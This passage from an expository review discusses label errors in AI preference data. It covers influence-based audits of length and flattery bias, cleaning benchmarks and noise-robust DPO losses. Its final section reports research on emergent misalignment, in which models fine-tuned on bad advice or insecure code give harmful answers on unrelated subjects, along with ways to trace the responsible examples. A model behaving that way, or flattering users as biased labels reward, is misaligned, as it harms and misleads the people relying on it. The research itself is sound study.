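2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, using the same random signs for every pair.
3. Divide the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 numbers each and add up the numbers in each bin.

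The dot product of two compressed gradients contains all the products in the original dot product, because each sign times itself is 1. It also contains unwanted products of numbers from different positions that share a bin, but these have random signs and tend to cancel out. The compressed gradients for 100,000 pairs take up 24.4 gigabytes.

Computing and compressing these gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours because it had to compute every gradient twice. The two versions produced almost the same scores, with correlations of 0.94 in the length test and 0.93 in the flattery test. This shows that the compression works, but not that either version predicts what retraining would do. Min and colleagues say that comparing their estimates with exact influence is infeasible for a large language model,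 and that the error may grow with model size.

### How many planted labels the scores found

Min and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen unreversed one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. They also reported average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking would be about 0.07 in the length test and 0.04 in the flattery test.

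| Score | AUC, length | AUC, flattery | Average precision, length | Average precision, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Low probability of the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Distance to nearest reference pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the reference pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |

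The second row ranks the pairs by training loss, since a low probability means a high loss. With the boosted trees, where the wrong labels were random numbers, ranking by loss worked about as well as ranking by influence. Here the wrong labels share a pattern that a reward model can learn, so many may have an ordinary loss. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, which is the same whichever response the label favours, so it can't directly detect a reversed label. The two distances compare the network's internal activations for a training pair with those for the reference pairs.

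The table omits a simpler baseline, which is to flag every pair whose preferred response is the longer one. This rule would catch every reversed label, because the preferred response is longer in all the reversed pairs, but it would also flag about 72% of the other pairs. Its AUC would be about 0.64, higher than any of the four alternatives in the table. Influence does better than this rule, so it must use more than the direction of the length difference, but its lead would be smaller if the table included the rule.

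Even with influence, finding most of the reversed labels would take a lot of reading. To catch 80% of the 984 reversed labels in the length test, an auditor would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only 14% of those would be reversed. To catch the same share in the flattery test, the auditor would have to flag about 7,800 pairs, of which 6% would be reversed.

Min and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, giving each three worked examples and asking which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For flattery, its lead was 14.8 points over GPT-4o and 11.9 over Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help.

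This comparison favours influence in two ways. The influence scores used reference pairs selected for the bias being tested, while the question given to the judges didn't mention any bias. The test also counts a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with an unreversed label, even if the crowdworker made a mistake. Both judges are models from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### Checking the original labels

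To look for biased labels that nobody had planted, Min and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with the original labels. They took the 100 most suspect pairs for each bias, and 100 random pairs from the same training set. Four people, two of them from the research team, read the pairs in shuffled order without seeing the labels. For each pair, they chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie.

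| Pairs | Readers preferred the other response | Readers agreed with the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Min and colleagues call the pairs in the first column of numbers mislabelled. By that standard, selecting pairs by length score finds bad labels more than three times as often as selecting at random. Some of these labels look like mistakes. In one pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The preferred response recommended an app for jump-starting the car, while the rejected response suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

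The list is useful for deciding which labels to read again, but deleting everything on it would be a mistake, because the readers agreed with the original label in 38 of the 100 pairs most suspect for length and had no preference in another 15. The list also finds only a small fraction of the bad labels. If 13% of all 15,000 labels are wrong, the 100 suspects include 47 of nearly 2,000.

Min and colleagues say the survey shows that labeller bias is not uncommon in real datasets. The researchers chose the 47 pairs because they looked suspect, so those pairs can't show how common the bias is. The random samples give a better estimate of how many labels are disputed, but they don't show how many disputes were due to length or flattery. The readers could also see which response was longer, and the two researchers among them knew the study was about a bias towards long responses. A better control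 for the length test would be 100 random pairs whose preferred response was the longer one.

The readers rejected the original label in a third of the random pairs from the flattery test data. These data come from the stage when Anthropic retrained its models about once a week and collected new comparisons of their responses. The two responses in each pair may have been closer in quality by then, which would make disagreement more likely.

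### A reference set that already contains the answer

The Concise set tests for a bias that Min and colleagues already suspected. The shorter response is preferred in all of its pairs, compared with 43% of all held-out pairs, although they describe the set's pairs as unbiased. If a reward model scored responses by length alone, any training pair with a longer preferred response would push it towards long responses and raise its loss on the Concise set. All such pairs would then count as harmful, including those in which the longer response was better.

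The reward model takes the whole text as input, so its scores are less crude than this, but they depend just as much on the reference set. When Min and colleagues repeated the length test with the other 3,492 held-out pairs, the "Verbose" ones, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the Concise ranking would give almost the same AUC, 0.200. With these reference data, labels favouring longer responses look helpful. Combining the two sets gave a result in between, which Min and colleagues consider reasonable though not optimal.

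They also built a concise reference set from HelpSteer2, the dataset with both ratings and choices. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied than Anthropic's, and its responses come from a newer model. The 145 pairs that met their criteria gave an AUC of 0.620, slightly below that of the simple length rule. The number of pairs probably doesn't explain the lower score, because 50 of Anthropic's own pairs worked almost as well as the full Concise set. Reference data therefore have to target the right bias and also resemble the training data.

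Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after reversing the labels of the most suspect pairs. The last column here combines the results for the two sets of held-out pairs:

| Training labels | Accuracy, Concise | Accuracy, Verbose | Accuracy, all 6,121 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Most suspect 3.28% reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Most suspect 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
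| Most suspect 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Min and colleagues emphasise the 14-point gain on the Concise set, but they chose which labels to reverse based on the labels' effect on that same set. Over all the held-out pairs, accuracy rises by only about two points and stays below the 50% expected from random guessing. The main change is that the model chooses the longer response less often, in 37% of pairs instead of 47%.

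If these figures are right, even the model trained on the original labels had learned almost nothing that carried over to new pairs, so it is a poor basis for judging individual labels. The flattery results are more encouraging. After the largest correction, combined accuracy on the 171 less flattering and 150 more flattering pairs rose from 64% to 70%. Training on the original labels gave 68%, a difference of only seven pairs.

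### Guiding a labeller towards an expert

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct how a labeller judged responses, rather than the labels themselves. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses from HelpSteer2 by a weighted sum of the same four ratings, which real annotators had given for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only their weights differed.

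Alice's weights were 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity, so she valued correctness most and disliked verbosity. One of the five versions of Bob had weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, in the same order. Suppose one response is a point more correct than another, equally coherent, a point less complex and two points less verbose. Alice scores it 1.23 higher (1.04 − 0.47 + 0.66) and prefers it, while this version of Bob scores it 8 lower (1.1 − 3.1 − 6) and prefers the other.

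At the start, Bob agreed with Alice on 73% of his pairs on average. The procedure for changing his weights was:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Score each of Bob's pairs by its influence on the model's loss on Alice's pairs.
3. Treat the more harmful half as wrong and the other half as right.
4. Find the four weights that best separate the two halves, using a linear classifier called a support vector machine.
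5. Give Bob these weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice then rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the similarity between their weights, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.45. The same procedure with the two distance scores made Bob's judgements worse. The reward model's accuracy on Alice's pairs rose by only 2.2 points, even though the labels were much better. Fifty of Alice's pairs were enough to correct Bob's weights.

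Step 3 treats half of Bob's labels as wrong, although only about 27% differ from Alice's. The procedure can still work because it needs only the general direction in which the two halves differ. Influence scores can therefore reveal a consistent difference in priorities even when they are unreliable for individual pairs.

Because there are only four weights, Bob might find them more easily by rating Alice's 432 pairs on the same four scales and fitting a logistic regression to her choices. The experiment rules this out by assuming he has no ratings for those responses, but a real labeller could produce them. Min and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that real experts and non-experts might also disagree about the ratings themselves. No human labeller took part in the correction, so we don't know whether people could learn from such feedback.

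### When disagreement is not an error

Bob's labels are wrong only because the experiment makes Alice the expert. If Bob were another customer who liked detailed answers, the same scores would measure a difference in taste. Anthropic's data have the same problem, since the company didn't define helpfulness for its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. For comparison, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

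An agreement rate can't show whether people are making mistakes or want different things. If every pair had a correct answer and people made independent mistakes, 63% agreement would mean each person was right about 75% of the time. The same rate could arise if nobody made mistakes and people had different tastes.

Part of the disagreement comes from the question crowdworkers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which reading the responses more carefully would not settle.

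Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one for each pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
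| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The most common cause in both datasets was that people want different amounts of detail, which is closely related to the length bias in Min and colleagues' audit. A reference set of short preferred responses favours people who want less detail. Some of the labels marked as harmful with this set, like the one for the locked car, favour bad advice, but others may come from people who wanted a fuller answer.

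A bias towards flattery is just as hard to distinguish from a matter of taste. One of the suspect pairs follows a conversation in which a user calls "God bless" a good sentiment. The preferred response agrees warmly and wishes the user continued blessings, while the rejected one is more reserved. Min and colleagues present the preferred response as sycophantic, but someone else might think it polite.

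*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise in a way that allows for such differences. A label is noisy if it doesn't match the rater's own true judgement, for example because the rater was tired or misunderstood the instructions. By this definition, a second person's disagreement doesn't prove an error, and showing the pair to the original rater again would be more informative. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting the mistakes or unclear guidelines that cause some disagreements, but recording and analysing disagreements that come from personal beliefs.

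Removing unreliable annotators wouldn't solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than their baseline, but there was no separate group of bad annotators. Inconsistency varied gradually from one person to the next, so any cut-off would be arbitrary.

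Many datasets don't contain enough information to tell errors from differences in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, have either one annotator per example or a single consensus label. Other developers collect several opinions and then discard the disagreement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed too much, and left out another 22% whose average showed no clear preference. This raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing judgements that disagree necessarily raises agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

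Keeping every judgement doesn't automatically fix the reward model. If 60% of people prefer response A, a Bradley-Terry model trained on all their choices should learn a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on only the majority choice keeps pushing the difference up. But Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every annotator's label favoured one response almost as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. The regression models had the same problem. One trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the responses in divided pairs 1.22 points apart on average, compared with 1.57 when the annotators agreed.

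A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that some people love and others dislike then gets a wide distribution. Predicting distributions raised the AUC for distinguishing pairs people disagree on from pairs they agree on by 0.16 over standard reward models. An auditor could use these predictions to decide which suspect pairs need opinions from several people before anyone changes the label.

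## Whether cleaning preference data improves the trained model

In the audit of Anthropic's data, readers rejected about half of the labels that influence scores had marked as most suspect. Developers also need to know whether removing such labels improves the trained model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, trained a language model on each cleaned version and compared it with a model trained on the original data.

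Most of their models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the language model being trained than under a frozen copy from before this stage of training. It puts the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model to increase that difference. A wrong label therefore pushes the model directly towards the worse response.

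### How the methods choose suspect pairs

One method has GPT-4o rate both responses from 1 to 10 and treats a pair as suspect if the rejected response gets the higher rating. Another takes a vote among six public reward models. Yeh and Li tried a majority rule, which treats a pair as suspect if at least four models score the rejected response higher, and a unanimous rule, which requires all six.

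The reward-gap method trains eight models on the dataset itself and averages their reward gaps for each pair, meaning the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. It flags the 10% to 40% of pairs with the smallest average gap. Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this gap, the method is close to ranking pairs by training loss.

The remaining methods are heuristics that don't evaluate which response is better. Two of them keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity. Others use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They divide a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. One version flags pairs in which this ratio is unusually low for the preferred response compared with the rejected one.

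Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, and the label favours a long answer with one bad tip over a short, correct answer. With invented scores, the methods could disagree as follows:

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 8 for the long answer, 7 for the short one | Keep |
| Majority vote | Four of six reward models prefer the short answer | Suspect |
| Unanimous vote | Two of six prefer the long answer | Keep |
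| Reward gap, lowest 20% | Gap of 0.5, when a fifth of all pairs are below 0.7 | Suspect |

GPT-4o might favour the long answer because Yeh and Li instruct it to consider the level of detail. The reward-gap method flags a fixed share of the data, so it flags the pair even though its models' ranking matches the label.

### Results on four datasets

In the main experiment, Yeh and Li first fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. They used Anthropic's data (160,800 training pairs), HelpSteer2 (8,677), UltraFeedback (54,825) and PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996). GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while people and AI systems labeled PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains harmful prompts. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave each trained model's responses.

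| Training data | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, suspects deleted | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, suspects flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, suspects deleted | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, suspects flipped | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, suspects deleted | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
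| GPT-4o, suspects flipped | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, suspects deleted | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, suspects flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Most complex prompts kept | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of 52 cases. Deletion by majority vote was the only method that raised it on every dataset. It also raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With five base models, it always raised the reward on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but in only five of ten cases on the other two datasets. One of these, HelpSteer2, had already gone through heavy quality control, which may have left less to remove.

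Yeh and Li suggest that the committee does better than GPT-4o because it removes more of the pairs in which both responses are harmful. They reason that GPT-4o has to pick one response, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But if each of the six reward models chose at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does.

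The unanimous rule's results are also hard to explain. It deletes only pairs that the majority rule also deletes, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the average reward, while the majority rule raised it by a third. Either the pairs on which the committee splits matter a great deal, or the results vary widely between training runs. The published tables give only one figure for each setting, so they don't show which explanation is right.

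Keeping only the most complex prompts, without using the labels, did well on three datasets. On the Anthropic data, this method discards over 96% of the pairs. Some of the benefit credited to cleaning may therefore come from better prompts or shorter training. A control that deleted the same number of pairs at random would help separate these effects, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

### Judges that share the cleaners' biases

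Yeh and Li also measure the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the new model's response at least as highly as the original model's. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 0.65 against the other. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored above 0.5, although only three raised the average reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels by majority vote scored 0.55, although the average reward fell by half. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone can shift a score by about six or seven percentage points in either direction.

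GPT-4o uses the same instructions to clean the data and to judge the results, so its judgments could favour its own cleaning. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o much, since deletion by GPT-4o had win-tie rates of only 0.49 on the Anthropic data and 0.47 on HelpSteer2.

The committee's advantage is more doubtful, because the model that measures average reward may favour the same kinds of answer as the committee. That model isn't a member, but Yeh and Li picked the committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models there had a common base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li repeated the measurement with two more reward models, and deletion by majority vote beat the original data on all four datasets with the first and on three with the second. The second comes from the same developer as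 a committee member, so it isn't fully independent either. They also compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 Anthropic prompts and reported high agreement, but a test this small can't rule out a shared preference for, say, longer answers.

### How developers curate their data

Several people judge each pair of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the developers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. For the later preference labels, annotators used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements for each pair and required them to span at most two points. Judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail this test because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points.

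The rule removes outlying judgements but can hide a split between opposing groups. If five people answer −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, the three judgements closest together are 2, 3 and 3. Their average rounds to 3, so the dataset records a strong preference even though two of the five strongly preferred the other response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the same rule. It includes pairs whose average rounds to zero but leaves them out of reward-model training.

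Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B scored above 80% on the hard chat questions in RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on Anthropic's data. They attribute the difference to data quality. But the datasets also have different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used far less human labour per pair. They collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people labelled a "gold" set, and language models labelled many more pairs with similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels, found where its predictions still differed from the gold labels, and collected more pairs like those. After eight rounds, they trained another reward model on the human labels alone. For the remaining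 millions of pairs, they kept a label if it matched this model's prediction and also matched either the language models' label or the best earlier reward model's prediction.

Their experiments suggest that the human labels matter most. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. More careful human checking also helped. In a separate test, annotators raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

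Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to train language models. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four tests before this training. Training it with one of their older reward models raised the average to 34.4, and training it with the new 8-billion-parameter one raised it to 40.9. The new reward model was trained on much more data, which was also better curated, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing bad labels.

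### Deleting a pair or flipping its label

Five of the methods in Yeh and Li's benchmark have two versions, one that deletes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. Across the four datasets, deletion raised the average reward above the level reached with the original data in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in 3.

If a share p of the flagged labels is wrong, flipping all of them leaves a share of 1 − p wrong. Flipping therefore adds errors when fewer than half of the flags are right. Deletion can't create a wrong label, but it loses the correct pairs among those flagged. Liu and colleagues asked people to check pairs that different reward models had chosen to keep or flip:

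| Reward model used | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and best earlier model together | 86% | 92% |

With the smallest model, flipping 100 labels would correct 57 and introduce 43 errors. With the two best models together, it would correct 92 and introduce 8 errors.

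The trained reward models reflected this accuracy. On an early version of the data, curation with human guidance gave an average score of 79.0 after eight rounds, and adding the discarded pairs with flipped labels raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the score was 74.2 before adding the flipped pairs and 74.5 after. But adding them without guidance lowered the score at seven of the nine stages (the seed data and the eight rounds).

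Some suspect pairs have no right label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that included no product data. Both responses tended to be generic or invented, so flipping the label couldn't help. Wrong flips did extra damage in their experiment because the language model learned to imitate the preferred responses before DPO began, so it was trained to copy the worse response.

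Reversing bad labels may add little over ignoring them, even when the reversals are accurate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) can give a suspect pair zero weight, which ignores it, or negative weight, which reverses its label. In simulations with clear-cut errors, a setting that reversed up to 85% of the incorrect labels estimated the true preferences no more accurately than one that reversed far fewer.

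### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer can also change the loss instead of cleaning the data. *ROPO* (2024) derives the effect of random label flips on DPO. If people prefer response A with probability P and a share η of labels is flipped at random, the best-fitting model gives A a probability of P + (1 − 2P)η. With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, this is 0.74. The model is less confident but still ranks A higher, as it does whenever fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Errors that depend on the content of the responses, such as a bias towards length, can be more damaging because they may affect most of the labels for some kinds of pair.

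*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a correction called rDPO. It assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, and replaces the loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the model scores A 1.5 points above B, as in the earlier example. Its loss is then 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.30 and 2.20. If A is really better and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which is the uncorrected loss on a correct label.

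The correction works on average over many labels, but a language model is usually trained on only one label per pair. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score difference shrinks as the difference grows. With ε = 0.2, the size of the corrected loss's gradient never falls below 1/3, so training keeps pushing a model that can memorise individual pairs to widen the difference, whether or not the label is right.

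In Yeh and Li's benchmark, rDPO on the original data gave lower average rewards than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's. Deleting suspect pairs by majority vote improved rDPO every time, but its rewards stayed below those of ordinary DPO on the original data. rDPO treats the rate of flipped labels as known, but Yeh and Li's list of training settings omits the value they assumed, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a wide range of values, from 0.05 to 0.2.

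Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback without adding any errors. They compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO, using three base models and seven test sets:

| Method | Approach | Beat ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Assumes a fixed share of labels is wrong, without removing the bias | 3 of 21 |
| rDPO | Removes the bias for a fixed flip rate | 7 of 21 |
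| Dr.DPO | Adjusts for how reliable each pair seems | 10 of 21 |
| ROPO | Noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering | 16 of 21 |
| PLC-DPO | Treats each pair as correct, flipped or a tie | 19 of 21 |

The two most successful methods handle each suspicious pair individually, as data cleaning does. PLC-DPO compares the pair's score difference, calculated from the model being trained, with those of recent pairs. A large positive difference strengthens the recorded label, a large negative one reverses it, and one near the average counts towards a tie. This requires no outside judge, but if the model has already learned a bias, the method could confirm biased labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged some of the responses, PLC-DPO led ROPO by 6.25 points on one test set and only 0.25 on another.

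rDPO does better in simulations. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, its relative error was 0.23 lower than ordinary DPO's when labels were flipped at random and 0.11 lower when the flips depended on features of the pair. However, every method was tuned on clean validation data, which developers rarely have. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance but didn't prevent it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, which is more realistic but requires a good guess about what makes people choose wrongly.

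### Hard pairs and rare prompts

A small reward gap can mean that the label is wrong, or that the pair is difficult and the label is right. Researchers disagree about what to do with such pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) compared training on all pairs with training on only the easy ones, using validation loss to measure difficulty. Leaving out the difficult pairs gave better results across four model architectures and two datasets. The benefit was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on a dataset with better labels. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, which reward-gap cleaning removes, on the grounds that they are the most informative.

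The share of wrong labels among the difficult pairs probably explains some of this disagreement, so a developer should read a sample of these pairs before deleting them. The developer also needs more than average scores to judge the result. TRIAGE lowered the average error for British cancer patients but made predictions much worse for those with the highest PSA, and a model trained on cleaned preference data could similarly fail on rare requests. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but they mainly report averages over each test set.

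Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tried to limit this loss in Anthropic's data. For each pair, they measured how confidently a language model predicted the recorded choice, then measured it again with one of the 15 most similar labelled pairs in the prompt. They flagged pairs for which these examples raised or lowered the model's confidence by an unusually large amount. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed errors among the flagged pairs 2.2 times as often as among random ones. They kept every pair whose prompt was rarely among the closest matches for other prompts.

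They then trained new models with DPO after repairing or removing the flagged pairs. Accuracy on the 8,552 test pairs rose by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 45 to 50 pairs, even when the cleaning did not use Gemini. On the test pairs whose reversed labels they had corrected, accuracy rose by 3.1 to 3.5 points. Models trained on preference data disagreed with the original label on 73% to 83% of the test-set labelling errors that Gemini confirmed, so choosing the better response can lower a model's score on a test set with uncorrected labels.

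## Finding the fine-tuning examples behind unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with wrong medical advice and other narrow datasets, but harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause it. One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious character from its earlier training, and that strengthening this character is an easy way to fit the bad examples.

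In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which of the bad examples are responsible for the unwanted behaviour. They measured that behaviour as the share of harmful answers the fine-tuned model gives to a fixed list of questions, so an example can count as harmful without raising any prediction error.

### Six thousand pieces of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets, each with 6,000 examples of wrong or unsafe advice on cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time, using low-rank adaptation. They then asked it 44 questions, from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another model rated ten answers to each question from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. It rated more than 95%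 of the answers aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% misaligned after fine-tuning on the career advice.

About a third of the questions ask for safety advice, and the model gave the most misaligned answers to these. Part of the 45% therefore comes from bad advice carrying over to new subjects, but the model also gave more misaligned answers about its opinions and worldview.

An influence function needs a quantity with derivatives, and a judge's rating has none. Paulo and colleagues therefore weight the gradient of each answer's probability by the answer's rating minus the average rating for that question. If two answers score 8 and 2, their weights are 3 and −3. Features that the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out, leaving the direction that separates good answers from bad ones. A training example is influential if fitting it moves the parameters towards the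 bad answers. One version of the score uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer with much smaller matrices. A faster version leaves out the Hessian and compares the direction of the training example's gradient with that of the weighted answer gradient, with similar results.

To test the scores, the researchers removed a fifth of the career examples and retrained the model 12 times for each selection, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe responses.

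| Career examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All of these examples contain bad advice, yet removing the least influential fifth makes the model worse. That fifth helps only because it dilutes worse examples, and a model trained on that fifth alone still becomes misaligned.

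The differences are larger when the model is trained on only a small selection of the examples. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential group than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential group. The rate mostly fell as influence decreased, so the scores are also informative in the middle of the ranking. Part of the difference comes from how well the models learned the bad advice itself. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the training subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

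Filtering looks much less useful for repairing the model. Removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowers the misalignment rate by only five points. About 300 random examples produce as much misalignment as the full dataset, so a filter would have to catch nearly all the bad advice to prevent it.

### What makes advice influential

One of the most influential examples told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another told someone to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples were often merely unhelpful. One recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one.

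These examples suggest that blatant errors matter most. To test this, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence. But choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did. An example's length and training loss predicted very little.

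Recognising bad advice is also different from finding the advice that causes the most misalignment. In a dataset that was half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the dataset that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's contained fewer bad examples.

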